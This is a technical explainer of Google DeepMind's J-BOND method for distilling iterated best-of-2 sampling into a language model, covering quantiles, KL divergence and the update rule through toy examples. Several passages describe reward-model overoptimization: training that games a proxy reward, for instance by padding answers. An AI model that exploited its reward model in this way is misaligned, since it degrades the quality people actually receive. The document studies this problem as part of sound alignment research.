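# Iterated best-of-2 distillation with a moving anchor: the J-BOND algorithm

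## Best-of-n sampling and why it is distilled into a model

J-BOND fine-tunes a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers for quality. At each training step, it draws two answers to a prompt from a copy of the model, picks the one with the higher score, and trains the model to answer more like it. The copy is slowly updated to follow the model as it improves, so small gains add up, in theory, to what one would get by drawing a very large number of answers from the original model and keeping the best. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced the algorithm as the practical version of a broader idea, Best-of-N Distillation.

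### Policies, rewards and the penalty for drift

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers a chatbot might write to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark room. The other is a structured plan with headings, a list for tonight and a list of daily habits. A language model could produce either answer, or countless others, each with some probability. The model is called a policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and each reply is one sample from that distribution.

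Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts these probabilities in three steps. Developers first train a model on example dialogues until it follows instructions. They then collect human judgements comparing pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The model from the first step is the reference policy. The third step starts from a copy of it, and the reference policy itself stays fixed.

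The score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people would think of the answer. Nobody can collect people's judgments of every answer that training produces. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives an idea of how loosely a reward model's scores match those judgments. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had found one of two answers significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had found the difference negligible or were unsure. The second figure is little better than chance, though some of that reflects the annotators' own subjectivity about near-ties.

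Researchers who want to measure the gap usually replace the people with a larger "gold" reward model. They treat its scores as the truth and use its preferences to train smaller proxies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton devised this setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses it, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

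Since the proxy is imperfect, standard RLHF charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. It looks for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute this divergence, one draws responses from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of how many times likelier it is than under the reference policy, and averages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that gave each of its answers exactly twice as often as the reference policy does would stand at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Meta used λ = 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones, and found the penalty useful for stable training and against high scores that human raters did not share.

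The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but it raises the true reward only at first, and then quality often declines. In the sleep example, suppose the reward model scores long answers slightly too high (Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF). Training would first produce fuller answers, which people welcome, but the score would keep rising as the answers became padded and people liked them less.

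### Best-of-n and the quantile

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not change the model's weights. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they used values of n up to 2,048.

A toy reference policy can give only four answers to the sleep question, each a quarter of the time. The scores below are made up, and the percentages follow from the definition.

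| Answer | Proxy reward | Quantile u | Share under best-of-2 | Share under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Have a glass of wine before bed" | −0.8 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.4% |
| "Just go to bed earlier" | 0.3 | 0.50 | 19% | 6% |
| Regular hours, no late coffee, a dark room | 1.9 | 0.75 | 31% | 25% |
| A long plan with headings and lists | 2.4 | 1.00 | 44% | 68% |

Best-of-4 returns the long plan only 68% of the time, because the four draws can repeat other answers and miss it. The quantile u of a response is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The output of best-of-n has a quantile of u or less only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. With n = 4, the chance of returning one of the two worst answers is therefore 0.5⁴, about 6%.

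Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of each response by uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's reward quantile, and by a correction factor between 1 and n that accounts for repeated draws. If rewards are continuous, so that no two draws tie, the correction equals n and the multiplier becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹. Long free-form answers rarely repeat word for word, so this is a fair approximation for real models. Under best-of-4, a response at the 0.9 quantile becomes 2.9 times as likely as before, a median response half as likely, and a response at the 0.1 quantile 1/250 as likely. The formula also implies that no response can become more than n times as likely as before.

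Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, whereas in the RLHF objective it would have the same effect as dividing λ by ten. The developer therefore doesn't need to calibrate the reward model's scale, but the ranking still has to be right. If the reward model ranks the long plan above the short list of tips when people prefer the list, best-of-4 still returns the plan two times in three.

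Despite this difference, the two approaches are closely related. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective weights each reference probability by exp(r/λ). Sessa and colleagues point out that the best-of-n multiplier has exactly this form if r is the logarithm of the quantile and λ is 1/(n − 1). Choosing n therefore sets the strength of the penalty, with λ = 1 for n = 2 and λ = 1/15 for n = 16. Because of the logarithm, moving a response from the 0.1 to the 0.2 quantile increases the reward as much as moving it from the median to the top, so the pressure is mostly to avoid bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the indifference to scale, makes the log-quantile reward harder to exploit than a raw score, but they warn that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimization.

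The drawback of best-of-n sampling is the compute it requires, since every answer involves generating and scoring n responses. A service that answers a million questions with best-of-16 generates sixteen million responses and discards fifteen million.

### Distillation and the two directions of KL

Distillation means training a model to directly reproduce the output of another model or of a procedure that takes more compute, in this case best-of-n. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), who worked on the same idea at the same time as the DeepMind group, motivate it in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* by noting that best-of-n cuts sampling throughput by a factor of n, while a model trained to mimic it answers in one draw. The extra compute is then spent during training instead of every time the model is used.

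Ordinary reinforcement learning also raises the reward without slowing the model down, so distilling best-of-n needs a further justification. Part of it comes from 2020 work on summarization, in which Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO (proximal policy optimization, for years the standard RLHF algorithm) at equal average reward. Human labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy in KL. The output distribution of best-of-n is therefore an attractive training target.

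Training a policy to match a target distribution requires a measure of how far apart the two are, and KL divergence can be measured in either direction. The forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), averages over responses drawn from the target. To reduce it, one draws n responses from the reference policy, keeps the best, and trains the policy on that response with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The forward KL is large when the policy almost never gives a response that the target gives often, so the policy learns to cover everything the target does.

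The backward KL, KL(policy ‖ target), averages over the policy's own responses. Reducing it works like reinforcement learning, in that the policy produces a response and training makes that response more or less likely depending on how probable it is under the target. A policy can achieve a fairly low backward KL by concentrating on one kind of response that is probable under the target and leaving out the rest. Using the backward KL requires an estimate of each response's quantile. Sessa and colleagues found that simple counting was good enough. They drew some responses from the reference policy (16 per prompt in their summarization experiments) and calculated the share that scored no higher than the response being evaluated.

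The direction of the divergence matters when the policy cannot match the target exactly, since an exact match brings both divergences to zero. Suppose the target answers the sleep question with short tips 49% of the time, a long plan 49% of the time, and a muddle of the two 2% of the time. These figures are made up for illustration and are not from the paper. Suppose also that the trained policy has limited capacity and can learn only one of two imperfect imitations.

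| Policy | Short tips | Muddle | Long plan | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out imitation | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated imitation | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |

The forward KL favours the spread-out policy, which preserves both good styles but gives a muddled answer two times in five. The backward KL favours the concentrated policy, which almost never gives a muddled answer but also almost never produces the long plan. Developers want neither result, so J-BOND's loss mixes the two directions.

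### Where the idea came from

Fine-tuning on selected samples is older than BOND. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample K responses to each prompt, fine-tune the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeat with the improved model until the reward stops rising. They describe the result as a model that learns iteratively from its own best-of-K policy. Part of the appeal was that sampling, scoring and fine-tuning can run separately with one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four.

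Meta did much the same for Llama 2, calling it rejection sampling, and used only this method for its first four RLHF versions before adding PPO on top. Up to the third version, it fine-tuned each model only on samples from the version just before. The models kept improving overall, but the third was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then mixed in top samples from all earlier versions and reported that this dealt with the problem, but published no figures. It kept the selection step for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt.

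RAFT and Llama 2 minimise only the forward KL, while Amini and colleagues minimise only the backward KL. BOND combines the two and adds a moving anchor, a slowly updated copy of the model. J-BOND draws its pairs from this copy.

For the repetition itself, Sessa and colleagues cite a different ancestor, a proposal from AI safety research. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train models on questions too hard for any person to judge. A person splits the question into parts, several copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person assembles an answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and the cycle starts again with better copies. (In their experiments a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, on five toy tasks.)

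BOND borrows Christiano and colleagues' alternation between amplifying a model and distilling the result, but it amplifies by drawing several responses and comparing their rewards. Christiano and colleagues use no external reward function and leave the goal implicit in the person's decisions. BOND uses the same reward model in every cycle, so it can repeatedly select for errors in that model's ranking.

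The BOND paper appeared in July 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a revised version by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), also titled *BOND*. Each training example from the target requires n draws, which becomes impractical as n grows. Both versions therefore distil a small n, two in the case of J-BOND, and then repeat the process from the improved model.

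## How rounds of best-of-2 multiply into a large effective n

Suppose a model has learned to imitate the better of two reference answers perfectly, and it now becomes the anchor. The next round picks the better of two answers, each of which was already the better of two, so the result is the best of four, as in a knockout tournament with four entrants. Two rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-4, three rounds to best-of-8, and M rounds to best-of-n with n = 2ᴹ. The effective n is the number of reference samples that a best-of-n sampler would need to match the trained policy. It reaches 1,024 after ten rounds and 1,048,576 after twenty, although each round compares only two answers. J-BOND relies on the same arithmetic, but its anchor moves at every step instead of in separate rounds.

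### Why the effective n doubles

Sessa and colleagues state informally that applying best-of-n M times is the same as applying best-of-nᴹ once. For best-of-2, let F(u) be the probability that a policy's response has a quantile of u or less, where quantiles are always measured under the reference policy. If rewards are continuous, F(u) = u for the reference policy, since half of its responses lie in the lower half of its own ranking, and likewise for any other fraction. The better of two draws falls at or below u only if both do, so each round squares F. This gives u², u⁴, u⁸ and, after M rounds, u raised to the power 2ᴹ. That is uⁿ, the distribution function of best-of-n with n = 2ᴹ, and its derivative n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the density.

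The same algebra shows how two samples can still separate good answers from slightly better ones late in training. A handful of reference samples will almost never land between two responses at the reference quantiles 0.998 and 0.999. But once the anchor has reached an effective n of 512, a response at reference quantile u is at quantile u⁵¹² relative to the anchor, which puts the two responses at 0.36 and 0.60. Each round spreads out the top quantiles, making differences there easier to detect in the next round. A direct best-of-1,024 target instead weights responses by u¹⁰²³, so the difference between 0.998 and 0.999 changes the weight by a factor of 2.8. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity to errors in the estimated quantile as one reason for keeping n small in each round.

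The doubling continues for as long as the rule is applied. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that the iteration converges when the updates are exact. Without any pull back towards the reference policy, the limit is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time under the same reward model. If the ranking is strict, this policy always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

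### The exact formula for discrete responses

Theorem 1 of the BOND paper gives the exact probabilities when responses are discrete. Write p for the reference probability of a response, u for its quantile, and u₋ for the share of reference responses that score strictly lower, so that u − u₋ = p if no two different responses tie. Then

probability under best-of-n = p · uⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹), with q = u₋/u.

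Sessa and colleagues prove it by sorting the winning cases by where the response first appears. If it first appears as draw i, the i − 1 earlier draws must score strictly lower and the n − i later ones must score no higher. This has probability u₋ⁱ⁻¹ · p · uⁿ⁻ⁱ, and summing from i = 1 to n gives the formula. The bracket corrects for repeated draws. In the toy example with four sleep answers, the long plan has p = 0.25, u = 1 and u₋ = 0.75. For n = 4, the bracket is 2.73 and the long plan's probability is 68%.

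Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the same distribution as uⁿ − u₋ⁿ. Factoring out u − u₋ recovers Theorem 1. The composition rule does not require continuous rewards, because a round of best-of-2 squares both u and u₋ for every response. In the toy policy, one round gives the long plan 44% of the time. The second round misses the plan only if both draws miss it, which happens about 0.56², or 32%, of the time. The plan is therefore chosen 68% of the time, the same as under best-of-4.

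Only the simpler expressions, starting with the multiplier n·uⁿ⁻¹, depend on continuity. This multiplier is a good approximation when the bracket is close to n, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ to stay near 1, so n·p has to be much smaller than u. An answer of a hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one by one), each with probability 0.8, has a p of about two in ten billion, so the condition is easily met even when n is 1,024. A one-word answer to a factual question can have a p too large for the approximation to hold.

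### How far the policy travels

The KL from the reference policy follows from the density. It is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ the average of log u is −1/n, by a one-line integration, and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n this is close to log n − 1. The table applies this formula and two others, explained below, to a policy that has completed M perfect rounds.

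| Rounds M | Effective n | Win rate against the reference | Mean log quantile | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 80.0% | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 88.9% | −0.125 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | −0.00098 | 5.93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | −0.00000095 | 12.86 |

Every round ends 0.19 nats from its own anchor, because the best-of-2 of any policy is the same distance from that policy. After ten rounds, the policy is 5.93 nats from the reference, not the 1.9 nats a developer might get by adding up the steps.

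The total KL divergence after several rounds is larger than the sum of the KLs of the individual rounds. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by 2v, where v is the response's quantile relative to that round's anchor. The total KL is the sum of the logarithms of these factors, averaged over the final policy's responses. After ten rounds, nearly all of those responses are at the very top of the first anchor's ranking, where v is almost 1, so the first round contributes 0.692 nats, almost the full log 2. It contributed only 0.193 nats when it ended, which is also what the tenth round contributes at the end of round ten. In general, round k out of M contributes log 2 − 2ᵏ⁻¹⁻ᴹ, and these terms sum to the KL formula. From about the fourth round on, each new round raises the total by close to 0.69 nats.

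The policy ends up far from the reference in KL, but it gains nearly as much win rate as any policy could at that distance. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate against the reference that any policy can reach at a given KL. Best-of-n falls short of this maximum by less than one percentage point, with the largest shortfall at n = 2. Perfect rounds of best-of-2 end on the best-of-n distribution, so they come just as close to the maximum, at least when the same reward model is used to determine wins.

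Papers from Stiennon and colleagues onwards had used log n − (n − 1)/n as the KL of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that for discrete responses it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, by giving it every time, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. With L equally likely outputs, the true KL levels off once n is around L. In another of their examples, the model has five possible outputs and the best has a probability of one in ten thousand. The KL stays flat until n is large enough that the samples are likely to include that output.

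Their theorem also shows when the formula is accurate, because the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above two in ten billion, the formula is off by less than a thousandth of a nat at n = 1,024. The bound grows with the square of n, so at n = 1,048,576 the same probability allows a gap of 440 nats. That bound is too large to be useful, though the actual gap may be much smaller. The gap does become large whenever n times the probability of the best response is much greater than 1. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that later work by Mroueh extends the upper bound to rewards with ties. The last column of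 the table is therefore an upper limit. Long open-ended answers should come close to it, at least in the early rows, but a training set with many short factual prompts will stay below it on average.

### Reading effective n off a trained policy

A developer who has a trained policy and wants to know its effective n can invert any of the last three columns.

The win rate is the most direct measure of effective n. It is the fraction of comparisons in which the reward model scores a response from the trained policy above one from the reference policy. If the trained policy matches best-of-n, its response is in effect the best of n reference draws. Together with the response from the reference policy, that makes n + 1 draws, each equally likely to score highest. The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1), as Gui and colleagues also derive, and a measured win rate w corresponds to n = w/(1 − w). The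 comparison has to use the same reward model that did the selecting. A win rate from human judges measures true reward and does not translate into an n.

Sessa and colleagues track the average log quantile instead. Its value under best-of-n is −1/n, so a measured average of −0.05 means an effective n of 20. This measure is much more sensitive to bad answers than the win rate is. If a policy gives a top answer 99 times out of 100 and an answer at the 0.01 quantile the remaining time, its win rate corresponds to an n of 100, but its average log quantile is −0.046, which corresponds to an n of 22. The disagreement between the two estimates shows that the policy doesn't match best-of-n for any n.

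Both readings are limited by the number of reference samples they compare against. Sessa and colleagues used 32 per prompt to evaluate their summarization experiments. By the same counting argument as before, a policy with effective n outscores all 32 with probability n/(n + 32). For n = 16 that is a third of the time, and the remaining prompts provide plenty of information about n. For n = 1,024 it is 97% of the time, and for n = 2,048 it is 98.5%. On a hundred prompts, the two policies would beat all 32 samples about 97 and 98 times, which is too close to tell them apart. For any single prompt, 32 samples cannot place a response more precisely than in the top few percent. Averaging over many thousands of prompts helps in principle, but the estimate then depends on the few losses. If the policy has reached 1,024 on 99% of prompts but is no better than the reference on the other 1%, the pooled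 win rate corresponds to an n of about 170.

KL needs no reference samples and does not saturate in this way. For large n, n ≈ exp(KL + 1). But KL includes every change in the policy, even changes that earn no reward, so this estimate can be too high. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in twenty with "Great question!", the reward model is indifferent to the phrase, and a policy with an effective n of 16 has come to use it every time. Selection accounts for 1.84 nats of KL, and the opening phrase adds log 20, or 3.0 nats. The total of 4.83 nats corresponds to an n of 340, though the policy's answers rank no higher than before. In general, each nat of drift that earns no reward multiplies the apparent n by about 2.7.

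Gui and colleagues' near-optimality result implies the same thing. Hardly any policy can achieve a given win rate with less KL than best-of-n does, so where the continuous approximation holds, the n inferred from KL will be at least about as high as the n inferred from the win rate, and often higher. An experiment in the BOND paper is consistent with this. Sessa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with two kinds of moving anchor and got the same increase in reward from both, but a clearly lower KL from one, so the KL formula would give different values of n for the two runs. Gui and colleagues also warn that KL is hard to estimate from a finite sample. In their experiments, policies differed widely in response length, but the estimated KL didn't reflect this. On short factual prompts, the n inferred from KL is instead too low, because the true KL levels off while n keeps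 doubling. For long answers, a sensible report would give the win rate as long as it can be measured precisely enough to distinguish values of n, and treat the n inferred from KL as a rough upper limit.

### Four premises of the rule

The proof assumed that every round ends in a perfect copy of its best-of-2 target. If training stops a little early each time and the policy reaches only best-of-1.5 of its anchor (the distribution function uⁿ makes sense for fractional n too), ten rounds multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, instead of 1,024. Such shortfalls are likely in practice. Gui and colleagues tried plain supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, which would reproduce best-of-n exactly given infinite data, and saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model. They got much better results by training on the worst samples as well as the best. J-BOND uses the plain fine-tuning loss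 for only part of its objective, so their result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to doubt that a fixed number of training steps achieves a full doubling.

The rule also requires the same reward model in every round. If one reward model ranks by accuracy and another by brevity, and the two rankings are unrelated among reference responses, one round with each gives a policy that is best-of-2 under each reward model. It beats the reference 67% of the time under either one, compared with 80% after two rounds with the same reward model. Ten alternating rounds give an effective n of 32 under each. BOND meets this requirement by keeping its reward model fixed, but a developer who retrains the reward model between rounds can no longer multiply the values of n from each round.

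Real reward signals most visibly violate the assumption that responses can be strictly ranked. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the reference policy passes half the time. The pass rate rises to 75%, 94% and 99.6% over three rounds, after which almost every pair is a tie. If a coin flip decides ties, the policy then stops changing. Its win rate against the reference (counting a tie as half a win) settles at 75%, equivalent to an effective n of 3, however many rounds follow. The proof of Theorem 1 handles ties by allowing any fixed order to break them, but later rounds then select for whatever that order favors. If the code sorted tied programs alphabetically, for example, n would keep doubling as the policy learned to write programs that come first alphabetically.

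A judge that compares answers in pairs can fail to produce any ranking at all. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Best-of-2 returns A when both draws are A (probability 1/9) or when one is A and the other is B (2/9), so A still appears a third of the time. By symmetry, so do B and C, and the policy still matches the reference policy after any number of rounds. A reward model that assigns each answer a single number cannot produce such a cycle.

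The last premise is that the model can still sample the good responses. The convergence theorem of Yang and colleagues requires the reference policy to give every possible response a positive probability, and Aminian and colleagues use a related condition, coverage, under which the reference policy must put enough probability on high-reward responses. A language model usually meets the positivity requirement, but a finite training run may never sample a response whose probability is very small. Suppose a kind of answer that the reward model ranks above all others makes up one in a million reference responses. Twenty perfect rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, which would return such an answer 65% of the time. But if the first round trains on 100,000 pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains one. The round then has no example to learn from, and the probability of that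 kind of answer doubles only if the model generalises from other examples. If the probability shrinks instead, the next round is even less likely to sample one. If it falls to zero, no later round can restore it, because best-of-2 only multiplies the probabilities that the anchor already has.

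## The J-BOND update, step by step

The doubling rule assumes that each round ends with the policy exactly matching the anchor's best-of-2 distribution. J-BOND moves the policy towards that distribution through many small weight updates. For each prompt, an update uses only three responses, one from the policy and two from the anchor. Sessa and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 2 of their paper. The J stands for the Jeffreys divergence, the measure of mismatch that the updates reduce.

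### The Jeffreys divergence

Sessa and colleagues define the divergence between the policy and its target as

J = (1 − β) · KL(target ‖ policy) + β · KL(policy ‖ target),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. At β = 0 only the forward KL remains, and at β = 1 only the backward KL. The main Gemma experiments use β = 0.5. The standard Jeffreys divergence is the plain sum of the two directions, as *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives it, so β = 0.5 minimises half of the standard quantity and has the same optimum.

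The two imperfect imitations of the sleep answers show the effect of β. At β = 0.5, the Jeffreys divergence is 0.66 for the spread-out policy and 1.11 for the concentrated policy, so the spread-out policy has the lower loss despite its muddled answers. The concentrated policy has the lower loss only when β exceeds about 0.81. An even mix can therefore still rank the policies the same way as one of the extremes, and how often this happens depends on the errors a real model tends to make.

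### One prompt, three responses

Suppose training is under way and the policy has moved slightly ahead of the anchor. The prompt is again "How can I improve my sleep quality?", and all the numbers in the table are invented.

| Response | Drawn from | Proxy reward | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hours, no late coffee, a dark room | Anchor | 1.9 | not needed | not needed |
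| "Try a cup of herbal tea" | Anchor | 0.7 | not needed | not needed |
| "Just go to bed earlier" | Policy | 0.3 | −9.6 | −10.0 |

The gradient ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Each part of the update multiplies such a direction by a number, which makes the response more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

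For the forward-KL term, J-BOND compares the two anchor samples and keeps the better one, here the list of tips. This term adds ∇ log π(tips), multiplied by 1 − β, to the update. It trains the policy to imitate the list, exactly as a human-written example would.

The backward-KL term uses the policy's own answer. J-BOND gives that answer a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor samples, and a reward of 0 otherwise. "Just go to bed earlier" scores 0.3, below both 0.7 and 1.9, so it gets −2.77. J-BOND then subtracts the log-probability ratio between policy and anchor, which is −9.6 − (−10.0) = 0.4, to get the return, R = −3.17. Subtracting the ratio penalizes drift from the anchor, since the policy already gives this answer about 1.5 times as often as the anchor does.

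The next step subtracts an optional baseline B, such as the average return of the other responses in the batch, from the return R. If B is −0.9, then R − B = −2.27. The baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples, but it reduces the noise. It also makes a reward of 0 informative. If the policy's answer had scored 1.2, between the two anchor samples, its return would have been −0.4 and its advantage over the baseline +0.5, so training would have made it more likely. A response usually gains probability unless it scores below both anchor samples.

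At the very start, policy and anchor are identical and each of the three responses is equally likely to be the worst. A third of the prompts then produce the −2.77 and the average return is −0.92. That average would be the same for an easy prompt and a hard one, whatever the scale of their proxy rewards. This is probably why J-BOND can take its baseline from other prompts and make do with one policy sample per prompt. (The REINFORCE runs that Sessa and colleagues use for comparison, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, draw two samples per prompt and use each as the baseline for the other.)

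Last comes an extra penalty of strength γ for leaving the anchor. Putting the terms together, the policy's weights move in the direction

(1 − β) · ∇ log π(better anchor sample) + [β · (R − B) − γ · d] · ∇ log π(policy sample),

where d is the log-probability ratio, 0.4 in the example. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the tips get a weight of +0.5 and "Just go to bed earlier" gets −1.14. With γ = 1 the second weight becomes −1.54.

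The minus sign before γ differs from the printed algorithm, which gives the γ term the same sign as the other two. The ICLR version writes each term as an ascent direction and puts a single −1 in front of the sum, while the July 2024 version by Sessa and colleagues puts a minus sign inside every term. Taken literally, both versions would make a response more likely when the policy already produces it more often than the anchor does, which would push the policy away from the anchor. Equation 19 of the same paper adds γ · KL(policy ‖ anchor) to the training loss, which requires the opposite sign. A larger γ slowed the policy's drift in the paper's experiments, so the error is probably only in the pseudocode.

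For Gemma, Sessa and colleagues averaged these directions over batches of 128 prompts and applied them with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ after 100 warm-up steps. After each policy update, the anchor's weights move a fraction η of the way towards the policy's. With η = 0.02, a weight that is 0.500 in the anchor and 0.510 in the policy becomes 0.5002 in the anchor. The pairs for the next batch come from the updated anchor.

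### Why the penalty is exactly 1

The return R subtracts the log-probability ratio with a fixed coefficient of 1. This value follows from the link between best-of-n and KL-regularised learning.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of the general result. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and divide by the total Z, so that the results sum to 1. Call this the tilted distribution. Expanding the logarithms shows that, for any policy,

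average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(policy ‖ tilted distribution).

The term λ · log Z does not depend on the policy, so the best policy makes the last KL zero and therefore equals the tilted distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this distribution's exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and credits Korbak and colleagues (2022) with a clear statement of the equivalence.

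Best-of-n is the case with reward log u and penalty 1/(n − 1), where exp(r/λ) is uⁿ⁻¹ and Z is 1/n. At n = 2 the penalty is therefore 1. In J-BOND the anchor takes the place of the reference policy, and u is the response's quantile among the anchor's responses. All values of u from here on have that meaning. The idealised backward-KL term therefore maximises

average of log u − KL(policy ‖ anchor).

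The anchor scores −1 on this objective, since its average log u is −1 and its KL is zero. Best-of-2 scores −0.5 − 0.19 = −0.69, which is the maximum. Best-of-4 scores −0.25 − 0.64 = −0.89, because KL increases by more than the average log u does. Moving the policy beyond best-of-2 of a fixed anchor therefore lowers the objective, so further progress requires moving the anchor.

Sessa and colleagues derive the same objective from the gradient of KL(policy ‖ target), which is the average, over the policy's samples, of ∇ log π(y) times (log π(y) − log target(y)). Substituting the best-of-n formula for the target gives n − 1 times the usual policy gradient for the reward log u, with a minus sign because the KL is being minimized. One line of their appendix mistakenly divides the reward by n − 1 instead of multiplying, which makes no difference at n = 2.

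For discrete responses, the exact reward has another term, log(1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹)/(n − 1), which comes from the correction for repeated draws. At n = 2, it lies between 0 and log 2. Sessa and colleagues dropped it after finding it made little difference. For long answers, the term is almost exactly log 2 for every response, and adding the same constant to every reward does not change the optimum.

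Because the penalty is fixed at 1, the size of the reward affects the target. Doubling log u would multiply probabilities by u² instead of u, and the target would become best-of-3. Any substitute for log u must therefore preserve its ordering and roughly match its magnitude.

### Where −log 16 comes from

With two anchor samples instead of the 16 reference samples used for summarization, counting can only give a quantile estimate of 0, 0.5 or 1. Even a very good response occasionally loses to both anchor samples, which makes its estimate 0 and the logarithm minus infinity. Sessa and colleagues call such an estimate too noisy to be informative and replace it with the two-valued reward.

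A random anchor response beats a response at quantile u with probability 1 − u. Two independent ones both beat it with probability (1 − u)². If the reward for losing to both is −c, the expected reward is −c · (1 − u)². Sessa and colleagues choose c so that this equals log u at the median:

−c · (1 − 0.5)² = log 0.5, so c = 4 · log 2 = log 16.

A median response therefore gets −2.77 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of −0.69, the logarithm of one half. Individual rewards are far from that average, so J-BOND relies on averaging over the batch and many successive updates to reduce the noise.

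Sessa and colleagues penalised only the worst outcome to imitate log u, which is steep for bad responses and flatter for good ones. They also tried giving a separate reward to responses that beat exactly one anchor sample, but saw no gains. A third reward value could not have reproduced log u, because the average reward is a quadratic function of u for any values assigned to zero, one or two wins. It therefore stays finite as u approaches zero, whereas log u falls without limit.

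The treatment of ties also matters for some tasks. In the main text, the rule penalises a sample that scores strictly below both anchor samples, but in the appendix the condition is "below or equal". The two versions agree when rewards are continuous. On a coding task with pass-or-fail rewards, the "or equal" version would penalise a passing program whenever both anchor programs also passed. The strict version never penalises a passing program, but it penalises a failing one only when both anchor programs pass. If the anchor passes 10% of the time, the strict version penalises one failing program in a hundred, so nearly all the useful signal must come from the forward-KL term.

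### What the crude reward aims at

The formula for the tilted distribution also gives the policy that this reward would produce on its own, with exact optimisation and continuous rewards. Sessa and colleagues plot the expected reward against log u but do not work out this policy, so the figures below are derived here from their definition. The density of the policy's responses over anchor quantiles is proportional to

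exp(−log 16 · (1 − u)²) = 16^(−(1−u)²).

Dividing by its integral, 0.522, gives the factor by which the anchor's probability for each response changes.

| Anchor quantile u | log u | Expected crude reward | Factor under exact best-of-2 | Factor under the crude reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
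| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.91 |

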